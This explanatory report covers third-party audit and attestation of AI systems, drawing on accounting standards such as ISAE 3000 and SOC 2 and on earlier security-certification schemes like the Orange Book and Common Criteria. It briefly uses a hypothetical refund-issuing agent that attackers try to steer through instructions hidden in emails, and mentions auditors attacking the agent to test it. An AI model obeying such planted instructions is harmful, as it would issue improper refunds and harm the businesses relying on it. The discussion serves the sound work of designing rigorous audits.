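# Third-party audit and attestation standards for AI systems, and how strict they become over time

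## What an attestation is and what makes one rigorous

In a third-party AI audit, an outside firm examines an AI system, or the company that builds or sells it, and reports the result to people who cannot easily check for themselves, such as customers, insurers, regulators or the general public. The result may be a long report or just a badge on a website. Many auditing schemes take their vocabulary and rules from the older fields of financial auditing and the certification of products and management systems.

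A company that wants to buy an AI agent to answer customer emails and issue refunds might be shown a certificate from an outside body. The buyer then knows only that this body has stated that something met some set of requirements. The certificate may cover the agent's behaviour, the seller's data security, or how the seller organises its oversight of AI. The outside body may have spent a month attacking the agent to test it, or a day reading policies. The buyer still has to find out who examined what, against which requirements, and who paid for the examination.

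### The parties and the money

Accountants have a general standard for attestation work, ISAE 3000, which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) wrote for assurance on anything other than past financial information. National bodies adopt it, as the Malaysian Institute of Accountants did in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022). ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, lists five elements of an assurance engagement. It involves three parties and a subject matter that can be assessed, and the auditor needs suitable criteria, has to gather enough good evidence, and must put the conclusion in a written report.

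The three parties are the one responsible for the subject matter (here the seller, or provider), the auditor, and the intended users of the report (the relying parties, such as the buyer). The auditor judges the subject matter against written requirements, called criteria. ISAE 3000 adds two roles, which are often filled by one of these three parties. The "measurer or evaluator" applies the criteria to the subject matter to produce the claim, and the "engaging party" agrees on the terms with the auditor.

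Whether an engagement is an attestation engagement or a direct engagement depends on who does the measuring. Suppose the seller of an AI agent runs ten thousand test conversations and states that the agent never disclosed one customer's data to another. An auditor who examines that statement and concludes whether it is free of material error is performing an attestation engagement. If the auditor runs the tests and reports the outcome instead, the engagement is direct, and the seller cannot turn it into an attestation afterwards by signing a statement.

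ISAE 3000 bars the auditor from being the responsible party, the engaging party or an intended user, but it allows the provider to hire the auditor. In many attestation engagements, the provider runs the system, makes the claim and engages the firm that checks it. A regulator, a legislature or the users could be the engaging party instead, but usually the provider chooses and pays the auditor, who then has a commercial reason to keep the provider satisfied.

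One organisation issues the standard an auditor uses, and another oversees the auditor. The issuer may earn money from the standard, because ISAE 3000 allows criteria developed for sale as well as those set in law or issued by recognised expert bodies. Certification bodies are overseen by an accreditor, to which they pay fees. American accounting firms are overseen chiefly through the profession's peer review, in which one firm periodically inspects another's work.

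### Attestation, certification, testing and advice

Standards bodies and accountants use the word "attestation" differently. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines it as issuing a statement that someone has demonstrated fulfilment of specified requirements, a definition reproduced in Gaia-X's *Attestation*. In this sense, certification is a third-party attestation about products, processes, systems or persons, as described in IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), and accreditation is another kind of attestation. Accountants use the word more narrowly, for a report in which an independent examiner gives a conclusion on another party's claim. From here on, "attestation" has the accountants' meaning, and "certification" means a certificate from an outside body that an organisation, product or system meets a standard. The ISO definition includes the caution, which applies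 to both, that such a statement is not by itself a contractual or legal guarantee.

A certificate's scope matters more than its name. Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, uses the example of ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI. A company can have excellent governance documents and still deploy a hiring model with biased outputs, which an audit of its management system will not catch. Brown's firm, BABL AI, sells audits of individual systems and so has an interest in making this argument, but the argument follows from what a management-system standard is. If the seller of the refund agent holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the buyer has evidence that the seller has a process for managing risk, but not that the agent will reject fraudulent refund requests.

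*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or the organisations operating them, and "verification" for confirming whether a specific claim is true. An audit may use both, but it also has to give others assurance. Brown describes assurance as a layer above testing, in which a practitioner weighs the evidence from tests and issues an opinion. For example, a laboratory can measure an agent's error rate very well without giving an opinion on whether the rate is good enough.

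In consulting, the client and the consultant agree on the work, and generally only the client uses the result. Accountants also perform "agreed-upon procedures", where they carry out listed steps and report factual findings without drawing a conclusion. Both kinds of work can produce a document with a respected firm's name on it, which a buyer could easily mistake for an audit report.

### How much assurance, and over what period

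An auditor's conclusion can be wrong. ISAE 3000 defines "engagement risk" as the risk that the auditor expresses an inappropriate conclusion when the claim is materially wrong, and generally divides it into three parts. For the refund agent, inherent risk is a language model's tendency to follow instructions that an attacker hides in an email. Control risk is the chance that the seller's filters miss those instructions. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's procedures miss the resulting failures. The auditor directly influences only detection risk, and so must do more work on a more error-prone system to reach the same confidence. Under the standard, assessing these risks is a matter of judgement, and auditors do not have to put a number on them.

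In a reasonable assurance engagement, the auditor reduces engagement risk to an acceptably low level and states a positive opinion that the claim is correct, in all material respects, under the criteria. In a limited assurance engagement, the auditor accepts a higher risk and concludes only that nothing has come to light to suggest the claim is materially wrong. This takes less work, so the auditor may select fewer items, rely more on interviews and comparisons of figures, and test controls little or not at all. In a limited assurance report, the auditor must warn readers that the assurance is "substantially lower" than in a reasonable assurance engagement.

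Limited assurance also covers a wide range. In the Malaysian Institute of Accountants text, it runs from just above a "clearly more than inconsequential" gain in users' confidence to just below reasonable assurance, so the report has to summarise the procedures. A provider and auditor may not switch from reasonable to limited assurance merely because the evidence for the higher level could not be obtained.

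American standards call the two services an examination and a review. Even in a review, asking the company questions is not enough by itself, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards* (2026).

Brundage and colleagues propose a different scale for companies that build the most capable models, with four AI Assurance Levels based on how much the auditor takes on trust from the company. They place the best current practice at level 1 and recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At level 4 the auditor could rule out materially significant deception by the company, but they judge levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. An accountant's "reasonable assurance" therefore does not match any fixed level on this scale.

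The period an attestation covers is separate from its level of assurance. The distinction between Type 1 and Type 2 comes from reports such as SOC 2, the American accountants' attestation on a service company's security and related controls. Suppose a seller says that a person approves every refund above $500. For a Type 1 report, the auditor considers whether the design of that control is suitable on one date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the control worked, for example by checking a sample of large refunds from the whole period for approvals. *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports*, a guide from the accounting firm Wolf & Company, gives 12 months as the common period and six to 18 months as the range. Both types are examinations, so a Type 1 report can provide reasonable assurance about the control's design without establishing whether anyone followed the rule.

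Unlike a certificate, a Type 2 report gives a buyer a description of the system, management's written assertion about the controls, and the auditor's opinion, together with the tests and their results. The *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) lists these contents in an appendix to a written statement on the cybersecurity of health benefit plans, hosted on the US Department of Labor's website.

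### The accreditation chain

A certificate is worth little if anyone can issue one. The main solution is accreditation, in which a body that oversees auditors formally recognizes that an auditor is competent and impartial enough for a given kind of work.

An international agreement is at the top of the accreditation system. On 1 January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026) replaced the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) and took over their recognition arrangements. Its members include national accreditors, such as ANAB in the United States and UKAS in Britain. Accreditors evaluate one another under ISO/IEC 17011, a standard for accreditation bodies, with support from regional groups. National accreditors assess certification bodies, which audit clients. ANAB's *Global Accreditation Cooperation* gives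 1 January 2029 as the anticipated end date for the IAF and ILAC marks, so buyers will still see them for some time.

UKAS sums up the aim as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". This saves repeated assessments, but it also means that buyers in every other country can end up accepting certificates from a body that a lenient accreditor approved. Nobody above the certification body in the chain examines the client's AI system for the buyer. Accreditation is evidence about the certification body, and it covers only the kinds of certification that the accreditor has assessed that body to carry out.

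### Seven components of rigour

Rigour here means how hard it is to pass an audit without deserving to. The failure rate is a poor measure of rigour, since everyone may pass a demanding audit if they prepare well. The table shows a strict and a lax version of each component in an audit of the refund agent.

| Component | Strict version | Lax version |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | A published limit on how many attempts at an unauthorised refund may succeed | "The provider takes appropriate steps against misuse" |
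| Scope | The agent as customers use it, with email and payment tools connected, in every version released that year | The underlying model alone, in one version, without tools |
| Access | Logs, code, incident records and interviews that the auditor chooses | Screenshots and documents that the provider chooses |
| Testing | The auditor devises attacks, repeats each one many times and samples real conversations | The auditor reads the provider's test summary and asks an engineer whether it is right |
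| Independence | The auditor sells the provider nothing else and discloses the fee | The auditor's firm also designed the controls under examination |
| Disclosure | Relying parties receive the scope, tests, failures and conditions under which the result lapses | Relying parties see a badge |
| Oversight of the auditor | An outside body re-examines a sample of the auditor's files and can withdraw its recognition | Nobody outside the firm reads the files |

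The accountants' rules are strictest about criteria. Under ISAE 3000, criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, where "reliable" means that different practitioners in similar circumstances would reach reasonably consistent results. Vague expectations do not qualify. Brown contrasts "the system is fair", which nobody can audit, with a claim that selection rates across demographic groups stay within a defined tolerance. For most AI claims, no recognised body has yet issued such criteria, so the auditor has to judge whether criteria written for the engagement are suitable. Under ISAE 3000, an engagement is more likely to have a rational purpose if the intended users helped select the criteria.

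An auditor may report on one part of a larger subject, but should consider whether that part meets users' needs and whether the provider is leaving out less favourable parts. Brundage and colleagues argue that audits of the leading developers should go further and cover the whole organisation, including systems it uses only internally, because a sound test of one component can support a false conclusion about the company. They propose giving auditors access to model internals, training processes and information on how computing power is allocated, and letting them interview staff. ISAE 3000 is less specific about access, but an auditor who cannot get sufficient evidence must qualify the conclusion, decline to give one, or withdraw.

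AI strains the older rules most in testing. An agent may answer the same email differently on two occasions, and Brown lists how many runs make a sufficient sample as an unsettled question. If an auditor makes *n* independent attempts at an attack and none succeeds, the 95 percent upper bound on the true success rate is roughly 3/*n*. So 300 failed attempts are compatible with a success rate of about 1 percent. At that rate, an agent that handles thousands of emails a day could issue many improper refunds. The bound applies only to the kinds of attack the auditor tried.

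The accountants' ethics code addresses independence through rules on fees, gifts, financial interests, long association with a client and the sale of other services to it. Brundage and colleagues would add mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. Because publishing a full report on an agent's weaknesses would help attackers, they suggest redacted public versions, with complete reports for boards and in some cases regulators. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" with power to revoke accreditation, modelled on the PCAOB, the American body that oversees the auditors of public companies.

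Strength in one component does not make up for weakness in another. A buyer gains little from excellent testing if the seller has since retired the model version tested, or from a wide scope if the provider selects all the evidence.

### Strictness on paper and in practice

Each component has a written form, set out in a standard, contract or law, and a practical form, which is what auditors do and what they accept. Either form can change without the other.

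Audit practice can change while the text of a standard stays the same, because the text leaves so much to judgement. ISAE 3000 makes the practitioner responsible for the nature, timing and extent of procedures, so a firm could halve its samples under price pressure or double them after a scandal without any change to the standard. Brundage and colleagues also warn that a conclusion about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks as the company alters the model or the software around it. An annual audit then becomes easier to pass undeservedly, even if the rules and the auditors' diligence stay the same.

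Audits held to a demanding standard can also be uneven. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires independent audits of very large online platforms, and the European Commission set the level at reasonable assurance, with ISAE 3000 as the benchmark. Brown says auditors could handle questions about process but largely lacked criteria for how the algorithms behave, and each firm developed its own. BABL AI had lobbied for ISAE 3000, which makes Brown's admission of a gap somewhat more credible.

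The text of a standard can also change before practice does. In February and March 2026 the American accountants' standard-setter published drafts that would, among other things, require more robust risk assessment in examinations, including for fraud. The Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* (2026) reports that the final rules would apply to engagements beginning on or after 15 June 2029. Firms that already work this way would have little to change, and others could keep their current methods until then.

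The international standard that applies to AI is still general. IAASB's *Latest On Our Projects* (2026) lists "AI and cybersecurity assurance" as one of the proposed additions to the board's catalogue of technology issues. IAASB staff are surveying how firms already apply ISAE 3000 to various subjects, with recommendations due at the board's December 2026 meeting.

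## From SAS 70 to SOC 2, 1992–2017

SOC 2 grew out of a rule for auditors of financial statements. These auditors have to understand the controls that keep a company's accounts correct. When another firm processes the company's transactions, some of those controls are at that firm. In 1992 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) issued Statement on Auditing Standards No. 70, or SAS 70, which let one auditor examine such a firm and report to the auditors of all its customers.

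### One report for many auditors

The AICPA's *Implementing SAS No. 70* (1996), a non-binding study of how to apply the standard, gives an example of a customer that cannot check its provider's work from its own records. A pension plan lets a bank's trust department invest its money without asking first, and the plan's only record of its investments is the statements the bank sends. The plan's auditor therefore needs evidence from inside the bank.

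The auditor could go to the bank and test its controls, but so could the auditors of every other plan that invests there. By the early 1990s, firms that processed data for others did not want a stream of visiting auditors, according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives. Under SAS 70, the bank hired one auditor, and its customers passed the report on to their own auditors. The University of Waterloo's *Panel on SOC 2 and SOC 2+ Assurance Services* (2025) includes a timeline that lists two earlier standards, from 1974 and 1982, as forerunners of SAS 70.

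The intended reader was therefore another accountant, who would read the description of the bank's controls and pick out the tests that mattered for one customer's accounts. A Type 1 report helped that reader plan an audit, but only a Type 2 report, which included tests over a period, could justify less testing of the customer's figures. The text of SAS 70 remains in the PCAOB's *AS 2601*, which tells the customer's auditor to ask about the professional reputation of the provider's auditor and suggests reviewing that auditor's working papers if the report seems insufficient.

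### Control objectives written by the provider

A control objective is a statement of what a set of controls should achieve, such as "only authorised people can change the payroll program". A regulator or a group of customers could set the objectives for a SAS 70 report, but the provider usually wrote them. The provider also chose the type of report and, in a Type 2 report, which objectives the auditor would test. It chose which services the report covered too, so a data processor with five applications could have an auditor report on three.

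The auditor did have to be satisfied that the provider's objectives were reasonable in the circumstances and consistent with its contracts. The AICPA's 1996 study added that they should be complete and objectively worded. An objective that physical access controls be "adequate" was too subjective, and the auditor should ask the provider to rewrite it. If a loan processor had no objective for recording payments correctly and refused to add one, the auditor should qualify the opinion on the processor's description. The opinions on whether the controls were well designed and working could still be clean, because they covered only the objectives the processor had listed.

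These checks protected little beyond customers' financial statements. Under a February 2002 interpretation, reproduced in the PCAOB's *AU Section 9324*, an auditor who found that a provider had no adequate disaster recovery plan did not have to report the gap if the provider's computers had processed data correctly during the period.

INAP's *When is SAS 70 not equal to SAS 70?* (2010), a post by a data-centre company, describes two facilities that could both pass. One has guards around the clock, cameras and time locks. The other has cameras, and guards only during the day. Suppose that both engage an auditor for a six-month Type 2 report:

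| | First data centre | Second data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Objective the provider writes | Only authorised people enter the server rooms at any hour | Only authorised people enter the server rooms during staffed hours |
| Control the provider describes | A guard checks identity at the door, day and night | A guard checks identity at the door from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. |
| Auditor's test | Inspect the guard's log for 25 shifts, including nights | Inspect the guard's log for 25 day shifts |
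| Result | No exceptions | No exceptions |
| Opinion | Clean | Clean |

At two in the morning, the first data centre has a guard and the second has a camera. An auditor could reject "during staffed hours" as an unreasonable objective, but that is a judgement call, and the provider pays the auditor. A customer would spot the difference by reading both descriptions, but not by asking only whether a report existed.

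What counted as a failure also depended on how the provider described its controls. In an example from the 1996 study, an auditor samples forms on which customers authorise purchases of securities and finds one without a signature. If the provider described its control as "we buy only with a signed form", the auditor reports an exception. If the provider wrote "we buy with a signed form or after a recorded telephone call", and the call took place, the auditor finds no exception and need not mention the missing signature in the report.

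### "SAS 70 certified"

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after a series of American accounting scandals, greatly increased demand for these reports. The AICPA's *Service Organizations* (2004) explains that section 404 required a public company's annual report to include management's assessment of its controls over financial reporting and an outside auditor's attestation. A company that had outsourced its payroll or claims processing now also needed evidence about the service provider's controls. CFO reported around 2006 that the Act gave no guidance on auditing outsourced controls, and that SAS 70 had filled the gap by default.

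Companies were also outsourcing more, and buyers began to ask for SAS 70 reports from firms whose work had little to do with financial accounts. TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on SAS 70 and Other Standards* (2006), a post on a security blog, quotes an article in which providers said they were getting more of these requests, often instead of requests for standards on IT governance and security. In the same article, Sharon O'Bryan, a consultant, said she knew of companies that collected the reports and never read them.

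For sellers, having a report mattered more than what was in it. Alex Carroll, co-owner of a data centre, recalls in *Is a SAS 70 data center certification like a fox* that prospective customers chose rivals with a SAS 70 report even though his firm offered better uptime at lower prices. His firm then got a report too. Carroll, who had been through the process, also suspected that a clever provider could pass with vague, simplistic objectives, although the auditor was supposed to prevent this.

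Many providers advertised themselves as "SAS 70 certified", although no such certification existed. In 2010 the magazine CFO found that NetSuite, a software company, was claiming on its website that its "certification" meant customer data was always backed up and safely stored. NetSuite changed the text after the magazine asked about it. Dan Schroeder, who chaired an AICPA technology committee and specialised in SAS 70 audits, called such marketing "grossly over the top". CFO reported that auditors feared customers would blame and perhaps sue them over failures the reports had not covered.

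Auditors had contributed to the problem. Schroeder told the magazine that providers often asked him for SAS 70 reports that fell outside the standard's purpose, and that some found accountants willing to write them. Jim Reavis of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, called auditors "complicit to an extent", because a narrow scope suited their business.

The best-known criticism came from Gartner, a firm that advises companies on buying technology. In a press release reprinted by InsuranceNewsNet as *Gartner Says SAS 70 Is Not Proof of Security, Continuity or Privacy* (2010), Gartner attributed claims of certification to "either ignorance or deception". Its analyst Jay Heiser argued that a Type 2 report proved only that the provider was carrying out the controls it had paid the auditor to examine. Gartner thought the report gave very high assurance about those controls, but objected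 that nobody had established whether they were the right ones.

Chris Schellman, who headed the audit firm SAS 70 Solutions, replied in Accounting Today's *Gartner Report on SAS 70 Audits Creates Confusion* that flexibility was the standard's strength, because no fixed list of controls could suit every business. That is a fair point about payroll processors and trust departments, whose reports went to accountants able to judge the objectives, but it is weaker for a buyer of web hosting who has no such expert. Schellman also reported that within weeks of Gartner's paper, customers were asking providers which "controls standard" their SAS 70 audits were based on. He considered the question illogical, but it was a sensible one for a buyer to ask.

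### The replacement, 2010–2011

The AICPA split SAS 70 into two standards. One covered how to audit a client that outsources work. The other, Statement on Standards for Attestation Engagements No. 16 (SSAE 16), covered reports on the provider and applied to periods ending on or after 15 June 2011. Journal of Accountancy's *Replacing SAS 70* (2010), by an AICPA technical manager, cites matching international standards as a main reason for the change.

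SSAE 16 was stricter than SAS 70 in several ways. The provider's management had to state in writing that its description was fair and its controls suitable. Auditors could no longer use evidence that the controls had worked the year before to reduce their testing, which SAS 70 had allowed if they added some current evidence. In a Type 2 report, the opinions on the description and the design of the controls covered the whole period instead of a single date. The auditor also had to disclose any tests performed by the provider's internal auditors. Even so, most auditors of providers expected little change in practice, according to the same article.

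SSAE 16 reports, which the AICPA named SOC 1, still dealt only with financial reporting, and providers still wrote their own objectives. The AICPA introduced SOC 2 for security and related matters. Its criteria came from two older products, WebTrust, launched in 1997 for online commerce, and SysTrust, launched in 1999 for reliable systems. In 2003 the AICPA and its Canadian counterpart merged the two into the Trust Services principles and criteria, which covered security, availability, processing integrity (whether a system processes data completely and correctly), confidentiality and privacy.

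From 2003, a provider could have an accountant examine its security against published criteria, but an AICPA vice president told CFO magazine that few American providers did. Customers were asking for SAS 70 by name, so a provider that chose the more suitable examination would have had to explain to each of them why it had no SAS 70 report. The AICPA responded with SOC 2, which put the Trust Services criteria into a report that looked like a SAS 70 report. Journal of Accountancy's *Expanding Service Organization Controls Reporting* (2011), by Chris Halterman, who chaired the task force responsible for the criteria, also presents SOC 2 as a chance for accountants to expand their business.

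SOC 3 uses the same criteria as SOC 2, but the report is short, leaves out the detailed tests, and may be read by anyone. At first it also came with a seal for the provider's website. Sellers continued to mislabel their reports. Data Center Knowledge noted companies announcing an "SSAE 16 SOC 2 Certification", which named the wrong standard and a certification that did not exist.

### SSAE 18 and the 2017 criteria

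SSAE 18, issued in 2016, reorganised the attestation standards. It gave SOC 1 its own section and placed SOC 2 examinations under the general sections on attestation and examinations. For SOC 1, it also placed more emphasis on how a provider monitors its subcontractors.

The change to the criteria mattered more for SOC 2. In September 2016, the AICPA published a draft revision for both SOC 2 and examinations of a company's whole cybersecurity programme (IAS Plus, 2017). The final version, known as the 2017 Trust Services Criteria, builds on COSO's widely used framework for internal control. The security criteria are also called the "common criteria" because they still apply when a report covers other categories. The criteria describe results, and the provider decides which controls will achieve them.

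For each criterion, the AICPA lists "points of focus" that a provider might consider when designing its controls. Colby explains in *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports* (2023) that the AICPA revised these points in 2022 without changing the criteria. The accounting firm AAFCPAs (2023) stressed that points of focus are considerations, not criteria, so a provider cannot fail merely for missing one. But EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) warned providers that they might have to change their controls and disclosures. Examinations would become stricter in practice if auditors started asking about every point.

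### A SOC 2 Type 2 examination, step by step

Take a company that sells software for storing personnel records and wants a SOC 2 Type 2 report for its customers.

Management decides which services, which of the five categories and what period the report will cover. This company chooses security alone, from January to June. The auditor considers whether this scope is enough to support an opinion and whether readers are likely to misunderstand the result.

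**System description.** The company describes its hardware, software, staff, procedures and data, and the controls it relies on. Published description criteria set out what this part must contain. The auditor checks the description by interviewing staff, reading documents and following a few transactions through the system. If the company rents its servers from a cloud firm, it can include that firm's controls or "carve them out", in which case the auditor does not examine them. Providers had the same choice under SAS 70.

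**Management's assertion.** Management states in writing that the description is fair, that the controls were suitably designed to meet the criteria and that they worked throughout the period. It needs a basis for this assertion, such as its own monitoring. It also gives the auditor written representations, for example that it has handed over complete information.

**Sampling and testing.** One of the company's controls is to close departing employees' accounts within one business day. Sixty people left between January and June. The auditor gets the list of leavers from the personnel department, draws 25 names at random, and compares each person's last day with the time the system shows their account was closed. A sample drawn instead from the IT department's completed requests would miss any leaver whose account nobody had asked to close.

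Inspecting records or repeating the procedure gives better evidence than asking the IT manager, but the auditor decides how many items to test. If three of the 60 accounts had stayed open too long, a random sample of 25 would miss all three about 19 percent of the time.

Suppose an auditor tests 25 accounts and finds that 24 closed on time and one stayed open for four business days. The auditor reports the sample size, the number of exceptions and what went wrong. If all 25 had closed on time, the auditor could have written "no exceptions noted" without giving the sample size, so a reader might not know whether the auditor tested 25 accounts or five. Interpretations in the PCAOB's archive show that this convention goes back to 1995.

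**Opinion.** The auditor then judges whether the late closure matters. If the log shows that the former employee never signed in, and a monthly review would have caught the open account, the auditor may conclude that the company still met the criterion. The auditor can then give a clean opinion and list the exception later in the report. If many accounts had stayed open and nothing else limited the damage, the auditor would qualify the opinion.

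The quality of the testing varies from firm to firm. KPMG, which sells these examinations and competes with cheaper firms, warns readers about generic test descriptions and heavy reliance on interviews. A customer can check for both in the section on tests if the seller shares the full report.

### What the provider may still choose

Under SOC 2, the provider could no longer write its own criteria, but it still had a say in the services, the categories, the type of report, the treatment of subcontractors, the controls and the auditor. It also gained some freedom over the length of the period a report covered. SAS 70 reports ordinarily covered at least six months, and an auditor who reported on less had to give reasons. Halterman wrote in 2011 that SOC 2 had no generally accepted minimum. Profisee's *Type 2 SOC 2 with HIPAA/HITECH* (2023), a software company's report on security and American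 health-data rules, covers three months, from 1 January to 31 March.

Under SOC 2, a provider also makes a less visible choice about how much to promise its customers. Management asserts that its controls gave reasonable assurance of meeting its "service commitments and system requirements", judged by the Trust Services Criteria, but the provider sets those commitments itself in its contracts and policies. The data centre with daytime guards could no longer limit its objective to daytime and would have to show how it controls physical access at all hours. But if it has promised customers only modest protection, it may satisfy the auditor with an alarm and a locked door, while its competitor pays for guards.

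### Which components became stricter

Criteria improved the most between 1992 and 2017, at least for reports on security, where published requirements replaced the provider's own objectives. Buyers pushed for this indirectly by demanding reports on matters that SAS 70 did not cover, and auditors wanted to avoid blame for failures outside its scope. Gartner's June 2010 paper probably did not start the change, since by August the Journal of Accountancy was already describing an AICPA task force working on the new guide. The paper did prompt customers to ask better questions.

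The written rules for SOC 1 testing became stricter, mainly because they banned auditors from relying on last year's results. The ban came with a standard modelled on an international one, and there is little sign that buyers asked for the ban. Scope grew to include security and privacy, though the provider still set its limits. Management's written assertion improved disclosure a little, but a good SAS 70 report already contained most of what a careful reader needs. Access hardly changed, since providers already had to give the auditor access to their staff and records.

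The provider still chose and paid the auditor, so independence did not improve in the respect that matters most here. SAS 70 had even allowed the auditor to draft the description and control objectives it would then give an opinion on, as long as the provider took responsibility for them. The requirement for a written assertion made that responsibility more explicit.

Oversight of auditors depends on peer review, and the AICPA classes SOC 1 and SOC 2 examinations as "must select" work. According to the audit firm Linford & Co, reviewers visit every three years and choose at least one of each. For a firm that issues hundreds of SOC 2 reports a year, that minimum is a very small sample.

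It is much harder to tell whether auditors did more work in 2017 than in 1992. The University of Waterloo panel noted that academics have rarely studied SOC 2, and its list of open research topics included the quality of reports and the causes of security incidents at companies with a SOC 2 report. Most of the evidence on practice comes from auditors, vendors and consultants with a commercial interest. By 2026 the AICPA's peer-review board was concerned about firms using software platforms to produce identical reports for different clients, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*.

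## Security ratings, certificates and website seals, 1983–2016

While accountants were turning SAS 70 into SOC 2, governments, card networks and browser makers set up other ways for outsiders to check computer security. Under some of these schemes, unlike SOC 2, someone other than the provider could choose the examiner, or someone outside the examiner's profession could punish a lax one.

| Scheme | Who chooses the examiner | Who can punish a lax examiner |
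|---|---|---|
| Orange Book (product ratings, from 1983) | The US government, whose own staff examine the products | The government, as employer |
| Common Criteria (product certificates, from the late 1990s) | The vendor, from a list of licensed laboratories | The national agency that licenses the laboratory |
| Payment-card standard (from 2004) | The shop or payment processor, from a list of approved assessors | A council that the card networks set up |
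| ISO/IEC 27001 (management-system certificates, from 2005) | The company that wants the certificate | The national accreditor |
| TRUSTe (website privacy seals, from 1997) | The website, by applying to TRUSTe | The US Federal Trade Commission, under general consumer law |
| Web certificate authorities (audits from about 2000) | The certificate authority | Browser makers, who can refuse an auditor's reports |

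### The Orange Book

By 1970 the US Air Force wanted to process classified information on mainframes that people without security clearance also used. Commercial computers could not reliably keep those people from reading it. In August 1983 the Department of Defense published the Orange Book, a set of criteria for judging which products could provide this protection. Its classes ran from D, for minimal protection, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. A C2 product controlled which users could open which files and kept a log. A B1 product also enforced labels such as Secret, so that no untrusted program could copy secret data into a file that people without clearance could read. A1 required formal verification, a mathematical proof about the design.

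Evaluators from the National Security Agency (NSA) and government-funded research centres examined the products. They were independent of the vendors, and their first results surprised some vendors. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes the evaluation of RACF, an IBM add-on that controlled access to mainframe files. An early draft of the criteria had named RACF as an example of a likely C2 product, but in 1984 the evaluators rated it C1. The surviving documents give no reason, but people at the time attributed the rating to the lack of a control guaranteeing that new files contained no data left over from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought this control would slow the machine too much. A competing product that had it was rated C2.

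The evaluators then became stricter, although the criteria had not changed. The Orange Book required little design documentation at C2 and B1, but by the mid-1980s evaluators insisted on much more because they could not otherwise understand the systems well enough to judge them. Vendors hired contractors to write documents that their own developers did not use. On an online forum where evaluators and vendors argued over interpretations, one evaluator defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Lipner, who reviewed the criteria before publication and later worked at Microsoft, tends to see these disputes from the vendors' side, but the forum's archive supports his account.

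These strict evaluations were slow and expensive. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson writes in *Security Engineering* that a typical evaluation took two or three years at taxpayers' expense, and that evaluated products were always obsolete. The market for them stayed small. By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had passed at B2 or above. Digital Equipment cancelled its high-security product that year for lack of buyers, and IBM gave its B2 operating system to a consulting company instead of continuing to market it.

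The government responded by asking for less. A 1987 policy, promoted under the slogan "C2 by '92", required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. Completed evaluations rose from three in 1988 to 17 in 1994, according to Lipner, but work on new products for the higher classes stopped. The evaluators had been under no commercial pressure to relax their standards, but government departments had been unwilling to buy the products that met them.

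### Common Criteria and the vendor's choice of laboratory

Only American vendors could enter the NSA's programme. European governments had their own scheme, ITSEC, so a company selling in both the United States and Europe had to pass both. In the late 1990s the Common Criteria replaced the two schemes, and the participating countries agreed to recognise one another's certificates. For all but the highest levels, they kept the European arrangement, in which the vendor hires a commercial laboratory, and a government agency licenses the laboratory and issues the certificate.

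A company that wants a certificate for a firewall writes a "security target", which states which parts of the product the laboratory will examine and what security functions they perform. The laboratory sets up the firewall by following the company's manuals, runs tests and looks for vulnerabilities. It reports to the national agency, which reviews the work. Patel (2026), a former evaluator at an American laboratory, stresses in *SoK* that the certificate covers only one version of the product, in one configuration, measured against the claims in its security target. The agency publishes the target and a certification report, but not the laboratory's detailed technical report.

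Each product also received an Evaluation Assurance Level, from EAL1 to EAL7, for how thoroughly the laboratory had examined it. A vendor could make only a few security claims and have those examined closely, so a product with a high level was not necessarily very secure. Groups of vendors or buyers could write a "protection profile", a common list of requirements for one type of product, but the American scheme did not require vendors to use one. A vendor without one could choose which requirements its product was tested against, much as a company could write its own control objectives for a SAS 70 report.

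*Certification and Evaluation*, by Anderson and Fuloria, describes several evaluations that were valid only for stripped-down configurations. Microsoft, for example, had Windows NT evaluated for workstations without disks, a configuration that few customers used. The paper also describes the IBM 4758, a device that banks used to protect encryption keys. It was the first product to reach the top level of FIPS 140, an American scheme that also uses commercial laboratories. The evaluation covered the hardware, but nobody had evaluated the banking software that ran on it, and Cambridge researchers extracted keys through that software. Most of IBM's customers had not known that the software was unevaluated.

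### Did the laboratories compete on leniency?

By 2006 an American vendor could choose among ten accredited laboratories and negotiate the price. GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, explains that federal policy had required national security systems to use evaluated products since July 2002. Vendors in this market therefore needed a certificate whether or not their customers cared about its contents. Those involved told GAO that evaluations had found flaws and improved the way vendors developed products, but nobody had measured whether the process worked.

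A vendor in this position has reason to look for the laboratory that asks the fewest questions. Anderson calls the vendor's power to arrange its own evaluation "a pernicious innovation". *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) reports that laboratories with high standards complained that those standards lost them business. The researchers knew of no laboratory that had ever lost its licence, although the threat of losing it should have deterred the other laboratories from being lax.

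Governments had their own reasons for not using the threat. In the late 1990s Britain and Germany opposed a French design for digital tachographs, the devices that record how long lorry drivers have been at the wheel, because they considered it insecure. French officials wrote a protection profile that suited French industry and had an English laboratory evaluate it. Objecting to the evaluation would have damaged confidence in Britain's own licensing system, and according to Anderson and Fuloria, Britain accepted the design.

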